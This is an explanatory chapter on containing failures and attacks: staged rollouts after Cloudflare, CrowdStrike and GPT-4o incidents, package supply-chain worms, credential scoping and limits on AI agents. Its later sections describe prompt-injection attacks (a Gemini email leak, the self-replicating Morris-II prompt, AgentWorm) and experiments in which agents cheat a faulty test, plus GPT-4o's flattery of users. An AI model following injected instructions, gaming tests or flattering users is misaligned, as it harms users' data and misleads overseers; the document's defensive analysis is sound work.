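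Disconnecting some customers didn't keep the power on for the others in mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Generators began disconnecting in Spain at 12:32, and the cascade took about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation. Spain lost all 25,638 megawatts of its demand and Portugal all 5,900, and no section of the grid in either country was left running on its own.

In March, ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the final investigation into the blackout. It found that many factors had interacted, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, and generators in Spain that rapidly cut their output or disconnected. Voltage then rose quickly and more generators disconnected. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) notes that this was the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage.

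That cause helps explain why the usual defences fell short. Power stations disconnect when the voltage is too high, to protect their equipment. But many of them also help to hold the voltage down, so each disconnection can make the problem worse for the rest. Disconnecting customers compensates for too little generation, but it doesn't lower the voltage and may raise it, because lightly loaded lines tend to run at a higher voltage. Safeguards that acted on each part separately also harmed the whole system at AWS, where the load balancers' health checks removed machines that the service needed.

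The 2025 blackout crossed the border between Spain and Portugal but did not spread to the rest of the European grid. TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout* records only brief disturbances in a small area of southwest France.

Islands were more useful during the recovery. Power Peak Digest describes how operators in Portugal used power stations that can start without outside electricity to supply small areas, then joined those areas into a larger grid. Some early attempts failed, and some lines disconnected repeatedly. Portugal's transmission network was fully restored at 00:22 the next morning and Spain's at 04:00. Reconnecting customers a block at a time keeps the waiting demand from overwhelming the first power stations to restart. A software company can do the same by admitting only a small share of its users at first.

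Digital Substation concludes that the blackout was a failure of voltage management, not of technology. ENTSO-E gives no single cause, but says the technology already exists for the improvements it recommends, which include closer monitoring, stronger operating practices and more data exchange between the companies involved.

Software differs from a power grid in several ways. Physical laws determine how electricity flows across the available lines, and when one line fails, the others immediately carry more. In software, engineers decide where traffic goes, so a region can reject requests from its neighbour and keep running. Too little load can also push a grid's voltage too high, whereas it does no harm to a server.

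Other differences make software harder to protect than a power grid. An island can supply any customer connected to it because electricity is interchangeable, but a cell can serve only users whose data it holds. A phone that can't reach its e-mail server may keep sending requests all night, whereas a household that loses power can't send the grid repeated requests. Power stations differ in design and age, but thousands of servers may run the same code, so a single update can give them all the same defect.

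## Releasing software, configuration and model updates in stages

If engineers install an update on a few servers first, a defect in it needn't reach the thousands of others that run the same code. In a staged rollout, they release a change to a small part of a system and widen it only while measurements stay healthy. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Validate the change with automated checks and tests, ideally by loading it into the same program that will use it.
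2. Release it to staff, or to a small group of users or servers.
3. Wait long enough for faults to appear.
4. Compare the group's errors, crashes and delays with those of users who still have the old version.
5. Widen the release to a larger group, then wait and compare again.
6. If a measurement passes a limit that the team chose beforehand, restore the old version automatically.

The comparison should cover the same period for both groups, because error rates change with the time of day. The early groups also need to resemble the rest of the system. Microsoft's load tests missed its e-mail defect partly because they concentrated on weaker machines.

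During a rollout, the old and new versions run at the same time, so each must be able to read the other's messages and stored data. The configuration update that broke logins across three OpenAI products did not meet this requirement.

### Counting fleet-minutes

Engineers can measure the damage from a bad release in fleet-minutes. One fleet-minute is the harm done when every server is broken for one minute, or 1% of servers for 100 minutes.

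Suppose a company releases an update to 1% of its fleet for 30 minutes, then to 5% for another 30 minutes, then to everyone. The update breaks every server it reaches, and engineers remove it as soon as they detect the fault. If detection takes 10 minutes, the outage totals 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 fleet-minutes. If it takes 60 minutes, the outage totals 0.01 × 30 + 0.05 × 30 = 1.8 fleet-minutes.

| Fault detected after | Cost of staged release | Cost of immediate full release |
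|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.1 | 10 |
| 60 minutes | 1.8 | 60 |
| 90 minutes | 31.8 | 90 |

Staging helps much less if engineers notice the fault only after the last stage. Keeping each release at 20% for another 30 minutes would cut the figure in the bottom row from 31.8 to 7.8, but it would also delay every good release by half an hour.

The right waiting time depends on how much traffic the first group receives. Suppose a service gets 1,000 requests a second, of which 0.1% normally fail, and a new version doubles that rate. If the first group receives 1% of the traffic, it handles 6,000 requests in ten minutes, so engineers would expect 12 errors instead of 6. A good version would produce 12 or more by chance about one time in fifty, so a team that released fifty good versions a week and reversed any with at least 12 errors would wrongly reverse about one. After 30 minutes, engineers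 would expect 36 errors instead of 18, and a good version would produce 36 or more only about once in 8,000 releases.

### Cloudflare's outages of November and December 2025

By 2025 Cloudflare already released its software in stages. *Code Orange* (2025), the company's plan to prevent further large outages, describes sending new versions first to employees' traffic and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on free plans. The release system could reverse a bad version automatically. Configuration changes skipped both the stages and the automatic reversal. A component called Quicksilver copied new settings to 90% of Cloudflare's servers within seconds so that customers didn't have to wait for changes to their security rules, and Cloudflare's engineers used it for their own changes too.

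One of the files that quickly reached Cloudflare's whole network belonged to a machine learning model that estimates whether each visitor is a person or a bot. The file lists the traits that the model examines, and a database query produced a new copy every five minutes because bots change their behaviour often. On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on that database, which caused the query to list many traits more than once. The file then contained more than the 200 traits that Cloudflare's traffic-handling software could accept. The newer version of that software crashed, and visitors saw error pages. The older version gave every visitor a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked real people.

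Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers had been making the database change gradually, but this didn't limit the damage because a single updated database machine could produce a bad file for the entire network. The gradual rollout also made the fault harder to diagnose. Each new file was good or bad depending on which machine had run the query, so the network kept failing and recovering, and engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, happened to go down at the same time.

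The first customer errors appeared by 11:28 UTC, and most traffic was flowing again about three hours later, at 14:30, although *Code Orange* gives the duration as two hours and ten minutes. To prevent a repeat, engineers have to release both the change and whatever the changed system produces in stages.

Less than three weeks later, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in React, a popular package for building websites. To block attacks on it, Cloudflare's firewall had to inspect up to a megabyte of each request instead of 128 kilobytes. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were releasing that change gradually when they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so they turned the tool off through the global configuration system.

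The command triggered a bug that had been in the older traffic-handling software for years. Engineers had followed the standard procedure for turning off a rule, but nobody had used it on a rule of that type before. The change went out at 08:47 UTC on 5 December and reached the whole network within a minute. Automatic alerts went off at 08:50, and engineers had reversed the change everywhere by 09:12. The failure affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

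If we use the share of traffic to estimate the share of servers, a failure affecting 28% for 25 minutes amounts to 7 fleet-minutes, equivalent to the whole fleet failing for 7 minutes. Releasing the update to 1% of servers first would have cut that to 0.07 fleet-minutes, even if detection and repair had taken just as long. Only 0.28% of all traffic would then have failed, which engineers could miss in the network's overall error rate. But 28% of the traffic on the updated servers would have failed, and almost none elsewhere, so comparing the two groups would have revealed the fault quickly.

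Turning off the testing tool wasn't urgent, because the tool had no effect on customers. Cloudflare was already releasing the urgent change gradually.

### Cloudflare's repairs

Cloudflare planned to use staged releases for configuration changes on all its production systems by the end of March 2026. Part of that work caused another outage on 20 February.

Some Cloudflare customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, and Cloudflare tells other networks to send it the traffic for those addresses. Staff removed prefixes by hand when customers asked, a risky process that engineers were replacing with an automated task. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the task's request for a list of prefixes awaiting deletion was missing a value, so the server returned every customer-owned prefix and the task began deleting them all.

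The task ran from 17:56 to 18:46 UTC and withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 prefixes. It reached only a quarter of them because it processed them gradually, at about 22 a minute. The rest would have taken nearly two and a half more hours. However, this was not a proper staged rollout, because the task had no health check to stop it. Engineers began investigating after 17 minutes, when one of Cloudflare's own websites failed, and took another 33 minutes to find the task and shut it down.

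Stopping the task didn't restore what it had deleted. About 800 prefixes returned fairly quickly, but about 300 others had lost their settings on Cloudflare's servers, and engineers finished restoring those at 23:03. (Tuber and Trumic say the incident lasted six hours and seven minutes, an hour longer than their timeline shows.) Some customers restored their own service through Cloudflare's website, but Laravel, which hosts web applications, couldn't because its prefixes were locked and only Cloudflare could unlock them (Laravel, 2026).

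Reinstalling the old code doesn't restore deleted data, so a team also needs a copy of the data from before the release. Cloudflare was building a system to restore saved copies, but it wasn't ready by the February outage. Hochstein (2026) observes in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* that such gaps are unavoidable, because a known risk remains until somebody finishes the repair. Cloudflare also planned to automatically stop any process that withdraws addresses too fast or too broadly, which could have ended the outage much sooner.

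In May 2026 Cloudflare reported that it had finished the repairs. A new system called Snapstone packages configuration changes and releases them gradually, with health checks and automatic rollback. Engineers have also split the service that runs customers' programs into separate copies for different groups of customers. New versions go to free customers first. In one week, Cloudflare started more than 50 such releases. If the bot-detection software can't read a new file, it now keeps using the old one.

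Cloudflare expects that the November fault would now reach only a small percentage of traffic before the system reversed it. That is plausible because the repairs address the faults behind both 2025 outages. But Cloudflare says only that its internal changes no longer take effect instantly "in most cases", and it gives no figures for the size of outages before and after the repairs. Starting with free customers also delays the discovery of faults in features that only paying customers use.

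### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike had made a similar distinction between code and configuration. On 19 July 2024 it released a file of rules for detecting attacks, which it classed as configuration data. The file sent more than 8 million Windows computers into a cycle of crashing and restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The code that read the file was part of a driver that runs at the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer.

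CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the rules, which could refer to 21 pieces of information, and the program on customers' computers, which supplied only 20. Tests and earlier releases had used a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st position, so the program never had to read a value there. One of the new rules required a specific value in that position, so the program tried to read memory beyond the end of its list. The software that checked the rules before release had approved them because it was written to expect 21 pieces of information.

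CrowdStrike had released the file partly because it trusted that checking software and partly because four earlier rules of the same kind had worked. But none of those four rules had used the 21st position, so their success was poor evidence that the new rule would work.

Even a small first group of real computers would probably have revealed the fault, because the crash came soon after the file arrived. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the computers that eventually crashed, about 80,000 would have failed instead of 8 million. Reversing the release would have protected the rest, but it might not have rescued those 80,000, because a computer that keeps crashing may not stay on long enough to download a correction. The first group should be especially small when an update could prevent its own repair.

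CrowdStrike concluded that it should have released such rules in stages. It began releasing them to successive groups, with a waiting period after each, and let customers choose when and where to install new rules. Ten days after the crash, about 99% of its Windows installations were back online.

### Amazon's review of March 2026

Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in a single week in early 2026. One had a very large blast radius, leaving shoppers unable to check out or see prices and account details for six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays a Financial Times report about a document prepared for Amazon's review of the incidents. The document originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back several months, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting.

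Roytburg also cites CNBC's report that Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop. Fortune (2026) repeats a report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues.

Amazon disputes much of this. It says only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. It denies that any of the incidents involved AI-written code, that it introduced new approval rules or that AWS was affected. Somebody might have deleted the reference because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing, so the deletion doesn't show which account is right.

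Amazon admits that its systems allowed an engineer's mistake to have a broader impact than it should have. A staged release limits the impact of a bad change regardless of how large a part AI played in it. Approval by a senior engineer makes a bad change less likely, but if the reviewer misses the fault, the change reaches just as many shoppers as it would have without the review.

### When the release is an AI model

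A company that hosts an AI model can change it for every user at once, without anyone installing anything. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The full release had been out for at least two days before the first correction, or roughly 2,900 fleet-minutes if every conversation with the model counts as affected.

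OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) shows that the company followed many of the steps of a staged release. It ran automated tests, asked expert staff to try the model and gave it to a small number of users. But none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model partly because the trial users seemed to like it, even though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

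A longer trial with the same measurements might have made OpenAI more confident in the sycophantic version, since people often enjoy flattery. Users' approval probably also helped cause the problem, because OpenAI had started training on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update combined this change with others that had each looked beneficial on their own.

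OpenAI decided to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the figures look good. It also considered an early trial for volunteers who want to give detailed feedback. This should help with faults that testers can notice in a conversation. Some harms, such as growing emotional dependence on the model, may take weeks to appear, so a trial of a few days would miss them.

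Companies that build products on a hosted model can stage an update themselves if the supplier keeps the old version available. They can send 1% of their requests to the new version and compare the results before moving the rest.

### Urgent security repairs

A staged rollout leaves most of a system on the old version for a while, which is dangerous if attackers know of a flaw in that version. In the earlier example, 99% of the fleet stays exposed for 30 minutes and 95% for the next 30. That comes to 0.99 × 30 + 0.95 × 30 = 58.2 fleet-minutes of exposure that an immediate release would avoid.

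If the repair is faulty and engineers take an hour to notice, staging prevents 60 − 1.8 = 58.2 fleet-minutes of breakage. This equals the exposure that staging adds, because every server without the new version still has the old one. Staging adds the exposure with every repair but prevents breakage only when the repair is faulty. If 2% of repairs are faulty, staging is worthwhile as long as a minute of exposure does, on average, less than 2% as much harm as a minute of breakage.

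If engineers would notice a faulty repair within 10 minutes, staging saves only 9.9 fleet-minutes of breakage, and the threshold falls from 2% to about 0.3%. But they can then also shorten the stages to 10 minutes each. Two such stages add only 19.4 fleet-minutes of exposure, which raises the threshold to about 1%.

For most flaws, an hour of staging is short compared with other delays. Equifax's servers were still unpatched when attackers found them, more than two months after the patch came out. But attackers can move much faster, and publishing a patch can help them find the flaw. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) cites a Google report that attackers now use AI to work backwards from patches to the flaws they fix.

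AI has also increased the number of fixes that engineers have to install. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). If each fix independently had a 0.1% chance of breaking something, the chance of at least one breakage would be 16% with 170 fixes and 75% with 1,400. If all the fixes come in one package, removing it to undo a bad one also reopens the flaws that the others closed.

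After a series of outages in November 2026, many people blamed rushed security repairs. The table gives each organisation's explanation, as reported by Grantham-Philips and colleagues and by Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, and the public evidence for a connection with such repairs.

| Organisation | Date | Its explanation | Evidence of a rushed security repair |
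|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12 November | Defect in a July fix | None |
| Federal Aviation Administration | 13 November | Router fault | None |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | Software bug | Unnamed sources |
| Apple | 17 November | Internal update | None |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 November | Scheduled maintenance | A named official and unnamed sources |

The evidence is strongest for the NSA, whose internal network for classified information went down. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had failed to restart after patches to PHP, a programming language in which AI had helped find serious flaws. This is compatible with the NSA's own explanation, because organisations often install patches during scheduled maintenance.

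The claim about the banks comes from three people who spoke anonymously to The Washington Sun. According to Stanciuc's summary of their account, Wall Street executives and the NSA told members of Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had overwhelmed their systems. JPMorgan has publicly mentioned only a software bug, which may or may not have been in a security fix.

Microsoft's outage fits the theory poorly. The July fix that Microsoft blames had already run for more than three months, so a few more hours of staging would almost certainly have missed the problem. Microsoft hasn't disclosed what the fix was for, so it may still have been a security repair. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them.

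Former security officials said in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime. This general warning is reasonable, even if it doesn't explain every outage. Nicole Perlroth, a former cybersecurity reporter, made a similar argument in posts quoted in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026). She put the average time before attackers exploit a flaw at minus seven days, which presumably means they start a week before a fix is available. If so, another hour of staging would add less than 1% to the time they have already had, although publication may bring many more attackers.

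Engineers can reduce the conflict by repairing the most exposed systems first, such as servers that anyone on the internet can reach. They can also block attacks while they test the repair, as Cloudflare tried to do for a React vulnerability in December 2025, but the block is also a release, so it needs to go out in stages too.

Cloudflare has since argued that the architecture around a flaw matters more than how quickly engineers fix it. If a server holds few passwords and can contact few other systems, an attacker has much less to exploit during the hours it takes to release the fix carefully.

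## Limiting what a compromised package, credential or AI agent can reach

Unlike a bug, an attacker can choose which component to compromise. Suppose 99 packages have 10 users each and one package has 1,000. A bug that is equally likely to appear in any of them affects about 20 users on average, but an attacker who can break into any of them will pick the one with 1,000. Attackers can also choose when to attack. They can keep a stolen password for months and use it on a holiday weekend, when few engineers are at work.

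Some defences against accidents do little against attacks. A staged rollout stops when errors rise, but code that steals passwords may not cause any errors. Engineers therefore also have to limit what each component could do if an attacker controlled it.

### From one account to hundreds of packages

Recent attacks on packages have mostly followed the same course, according to GitHub, which hosts software projects and runs NPM. Attackers take over a maintainer's account, or the build system that turns a project's source code into a package and publishes it. They release a new version with malicious code. Other developers' computers and build systems install it, often automatically, and the code searches them for credentials, such as passwords, keys and tokens (strings of characters that programs use in place of passwords). Some of these credentials let the attackers publish more packages,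 and the process repeats.

In September 2025, a worm (a program that spreads by itself) known as Shai-Hulud compromised more than 500 NPM packages, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The worm collected credentials for GitHub and for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, posted them publicly, and used its victims' NPM accounts to add itself to their other packages.

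GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* dates the first warning to 14 September. GitHub removed more than 500 packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm. CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025), first published on 29 September, reported that the number of affected packages was still growing. Some of the affected packages belonged to CrowdStrike, the security company that released the faulty update of July 2024.

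On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. LiteLLM is a gateway that lets a program send requests to many companies' AI models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that ran in LiteLLM's build system. According to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), attackers had compromised Trivy on 19 March, and they compromised another Python package, telnyx, on 27 March.

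PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions. The first user reported them after 79 minutes, and PyPI took another 72 minutes to quarantine the package. LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, and InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports over 40,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are probably more accurate, because it runs the package index and has the records. There were fewer victims than downloads, since one build system may download the same package many times a day.

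A bug in the malicious code helped to expose the attackers. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys*, the bug made the code start endless copies of itself, which crashed the computers it ran on. Otherwise, the theft could have continued for much longer.

Self-spreading attacks on packages became routine during 2026 (Trent, 2026, *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*). One of the largest, ChainDrop, began on 4 August with one maintainer's GitHub account. By the next day it had reached more than 430 packages with a combined two billion installations a month (Muncaster, 2026, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*).

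### Pinning versions and waiting

Developers can pin a package by specifying the exact version to install. A lock file also pins the indirect dependencies and records a fingerprint of each package so that an altered copy won't install. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations weren't pinned and fetched the latest version. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the program, pinned its dependencies and was unaffected.

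*Pinning Is Futile* (2025) simulated a year of dependency changes and found that pinning only direct dependencies could be useless or even harmful for projects with 498 or more direct and indirect dependencies, about a quarter of those it examined. Pinning inside 100 carefully chosen packages cut the average spread of a malicious update across NPM by nearly 30%, so a few maintainers could protect many other people.

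Pinning delays bug fixes until somebody changes the pins. A waiting period, or cooldown, then stops them from adopting a version that is only an hour old. A company that installed the newest LiteLLM once a day, at a random time, had about an 11% chance of getting a malicious version on 24 March, and a build system that did so every hour was certain to get one. A three-day cooldown would have protected both.

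*package managers need to cool down* (2026) recounts that William Woodruff, an early advocate of cooldowns, examined ten attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week. A 14-day cooldown would have stopped all but one. *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) objects that attacks are discovered quickly partly because some people install new versions immediately, so these figures may not hold once everybody waits. The crashes that exposed the LiteLLM attack support this objection.

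However, some detection doesn't depend on victims. GitHub scans every new package version on NPM, where people publish more than 30,000 packages a day, hundreds of which contain malicious code. A person confirms each detection before GitHub acts, and a cooldown allows time for this. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* proposes that the package store should hold every release for a few days. Nobody would then have to install a release before everyone else, and maintainers would have time to notice a release they hadn't made.

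Few projects chose to delay updates when they had to turn the delay on themselves. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies. Only 135 had tried its cooldown setting, which delays updates, by the end of April 2026, most often with a delay of seven days. In July, GitHub made a three-day delay the default. Urgent security fixes skip the delay, but ordinary improvements now arrive three days later by default.

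### Isolated builds and short-lived credentials

An isolated build runs on a temporary machine that holds only what the build needs. A scanner, for example, needs to read a project's code but doesn't need the credential for publishing the package. Keeping that credential on a separate machine prevents a compromised scanner from publishing anything. After the attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its system with isolated environments and a clearer separation between steps.

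Build machines should also block code that the build doesn't need. Many malicious packages act through install scripts, which run as soon as a package is installed. npm version 12 turns these scripts off by default. Several popular packages need them, so developers have to approve those scripts individually. Isolated builds can also be slower, since a fresh machine may have to download everything again.

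Attackers can use a stolen credential only until it expires. A one-year token stolen at a random point in its life works for another six months on average, and a seven-day token for another three and a half days. GitHub planned to limit npm's publishing tokens to seven days, but ChainDrop reached hundreds of packages in about one day.

Trusted publishing shortens the period much further by giving the build system a new credential for each release, which expires soon afterwards. But malicious code already running inside the build can use the credential before it expires, and Microsoft found that ChainDrop could do this. Packages published this way carry valid provenance, a signed record of the build system that produced them, so provenance can't show that the code is safe.

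NPM now also offers staged publishing, which holds a release until a person approves it with a second proof of identity. This would stop a worm that had taken over only the build system. However, the project can't release anything, even an urgent fix, when no approver is available.

### What one credential can open

Separate credentials stop one theft from exposing unrelated work. Microsoft found that a single stolen token let ChainDrop publish malicious versions of every package the token's owner could publish. If a maintainer of twenty packages had used a separate token for each and kept the tokens on different machines, only one package would have been compromised, though few volunteers would want to manage twenty tokens.

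Least privilege means giving each account or program only the permissions it needs. Suppose a company has 12 teams, each with five services and its own build server. At first, every server holds a copy of one broad credential that can change all 60 services. The company then replaces it with 12 narrow credentials, each of which can change only one team's services. The last column of the table shows what happens if one team's server can also read the store that holds all 12 credentials.

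| | One broad credential | 12 narrow credentials | 12 narrow, but one server can read the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services reachable from an average server | 60 | 5 | 9.6 |
| Services reachable from the server an attacker would choose | 60 | 5 | 60 |
| Expected services exposed each month, if each server has a 1% chance of a break-in | 6.8 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Dividing this credential cuts the average harm elevenfold, whereas dividing a service into cells may not lower it. The reduction is this large because the company had kept the broad credential in 12 places, and a thief needed to break into only one of them. With one forgotten permission, shown in the last column, the average nearly doubles but stays far below the broad credential's, and an attacker who finds the right server can again reach everything.

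The company now has 12 credentials to renew, and work that involves several teams has to wait until someone grants permission. Missing permissions also break things in ways that take time to diagnose, so busy engineers are tempted to grant too many. Checking which permissions each credential has used in the past few months helps identify unneeded permissions.

### Revoking credentials

Quarantining a malicious package stops new installations, but the attackers still have whatever they copied. LiteLLM told everyone who had installed the malicious versions to replace every credential on the affected machines. Revoking LiteLLM's own exposed token in the five days between the compromise of Trivy and the attack on LiteLLM would have made that token useless to the attackers.

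Microsoft advises using a clean computer to revoke credentials, since malicious code on the infected one may steal the replacements too. In some cases ChainDrop installed code that could do damage when a stolen token stopped working, so the infected machine should be disconnected from the network before any tokens are revoked. In June 2026 GitHub began letting large organisations revoke all of a user's credentials at once.

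Revocation also stops legitimate programs that use the same credential, so a false alarm can cause an outage. GitHub makes a similar tradeoff for the most important npm accounts, which can't publish anything for 72 hours after a maintainer changes email address or logs in with a recovery code. The delay gives the real owner time to recover a stolen account, but it also prevents a maintainer who has only lost a phone from publishing a fix.

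### Nested limits on AI agents

ChainDrop also changed the settings of AI coding tools in its victims' projects so that opening an infected project with one of these tools could start the worm again. Coding agents are attractive to attackers because they can execute commands and often run with a developer's credentials.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) recommends surrounding an agent with several layers of limits, so that if an inner layer fails, an outer one still contains the damage. The paper says tighter limits also make an agent less capable, but doesn't measure by how much. The table shows limits for an agent that pays a small company's bills.

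| Limit on | Example | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Only this year's invoices | The agent can't compare a bill with last year's |
| Network | Only the accounting program and the bank | It can't look up a supplier's new address |
| Speed | 20 payments an hour | A backlog takes longer to clear |
| Spending | $2,000 a day | Large bills have to wait |
| Irreversible actions | A person approves each new payee | New suppliers don't get paid overnight |

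If a forged invoice fools the agent, an employee may catch it at the approval step. If the employee approves it anyway, the company loses at most $2,000 that day. Software outside the AI model has to enforce these limits, because an attacker who can mislead the model can also get it to ignore its instructions.

Asking a person to approve every action an AI agent takes works badly. If the agent takes 200 actions a day and each needs 30 seconds of review, the reviewer must spend 100 minutes a day on approvals and will soon stop reading them. Huang and Zhou suggest sorting actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone could undo them. Software then blocks the most dangerous actions, allows the harmless ones and sends the rest to a person. If only ten of the 200 need review, the work takes five minutes a day.

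Limits can also make an agent more useful. Huang and Zhou give the example of OpenAI's Codex, which can work without asking for permission because it runs in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what it can change.

Spending limits have to cover the whole fleet as well as each agent. The 400 refund agents in the earlier example each had a $1,000 limit, but together they could lose $400,000. A combined limit of $20,000 an hour would cap the loss at $20,000 if staff noticed within the hour. But a few compromised agents could use up the combined limit and leave honest customers waiting for refunds.

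A company can enforce such limits only on its own agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments where nobody is in charge. In an open environment, a company can refuse messages from an outside agent or cap what its own agent will pay, but it can't revoke the outside agent's credentials or switch it off.

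### When an agent reads a stranger's text

Language models receive both their instructions and the material they work on as text, and they can't reliably tell the two apart. This becomes dangerous when an agent reads untrusted text, has access to private data and can send information out. For example, if an assistant can read incoming e-mail, search its owner's old messages and send replies, a stranger could e-mail it instructions to find private messages and forward them. The stranger wouldn't need a password, because the owner has already given the assistant every permission the attack uses.

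*Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) demonstrated such an attack on Google's Gemini assistant. An e-mail to a Gmail user led the assistant to open a web address containing the subject line of another of the user's messages, which revealed that subject line to whoever ran the website. An assistant that can't send e-mail may therefore still be able to leak data through the web addresses it opens.

Removing any one of the three abilities blocks this attack but makes the assistant less useful. If it ignores e-mail from strangers, it can't help with most of an inbox. If it can't read old messages, it can't answer a customer's question about an order. If it can only write drafts, someone has to read and send each one, and the assistant mustn't be able to open web pages either.

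A company can keep more of an agent's usefulness by dividing the work between two agents. The first reads the stranger's e-mail, has no access to private data and passes on only an order number. The second looks up the order and never sees the e-mail. This protection fails if the first agent can also pass on free text, because that text may contain the stranger's instructions. The two agents also can't handle requests that require passing on more than an order number.

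### Experiments on spread between agents

An agent that follows instructions in a stranger's text may also pass them on. In 2024 Cohen and colleagues built Morris-II, a self-replicating prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as text designed to override an assistant's instructions, do some harm and make the assistant copy the text into its output. Cohen's team tested it on e-mail assistants in a controlled setting, using 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. An assistant could retrieve a poisoned message and copy its instructions into a new e-mail, along with private information.

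Recipients didn't have to click on anything, but the worm could spread only if their assistants stored and processed incoming mail automatically. The private information went to other people in the chain, not necessarily to the attacker. The experiment proved that such a worm was possible, but it didn't show one spreading on public e-mail systems.

Later work extended the idea to other agents. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) describes research by Lee and Tiwari on malicious instructions that pass between cooperating agents. In *AgentWorm* (2026), an attack spread up to five steps in isolated test networks. It weakened as it spread, mainly because the models garbled the text they passed on.

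Agents can also pick up bad behaviour without an attacker. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told agents not to write code just to pass particular tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code just to pass the faulty test. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it played.

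In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Each network included one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings that the test was faulty.

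Copying explains only part of the gap between 44% and 2%. Each network had 191 agents that weren't planted, and the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of the first 11% can't have copied it. In a smaller experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six teammates' honest code fail the test. When the record was empty, none of 155 agents cheated in teams of 7, and only 2 of 159 did in teams of 256. The faulty test seems to have been a common cause that led some agents to cheat independently, and copying then added to the number.

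Vaid found stronger evidence for copying in experiments that controlled what each agent saw. Adding one teammate's cheat to the team's shared record, marked as accepted, raised cheating from 44% to 96% in OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% in the older gpt-4.1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which models copy more may depend on the task.

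Cheating spread even after it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests deleting rejected work from the record. Nobody has tested this yet, and it would also hide useful information about what had failed.

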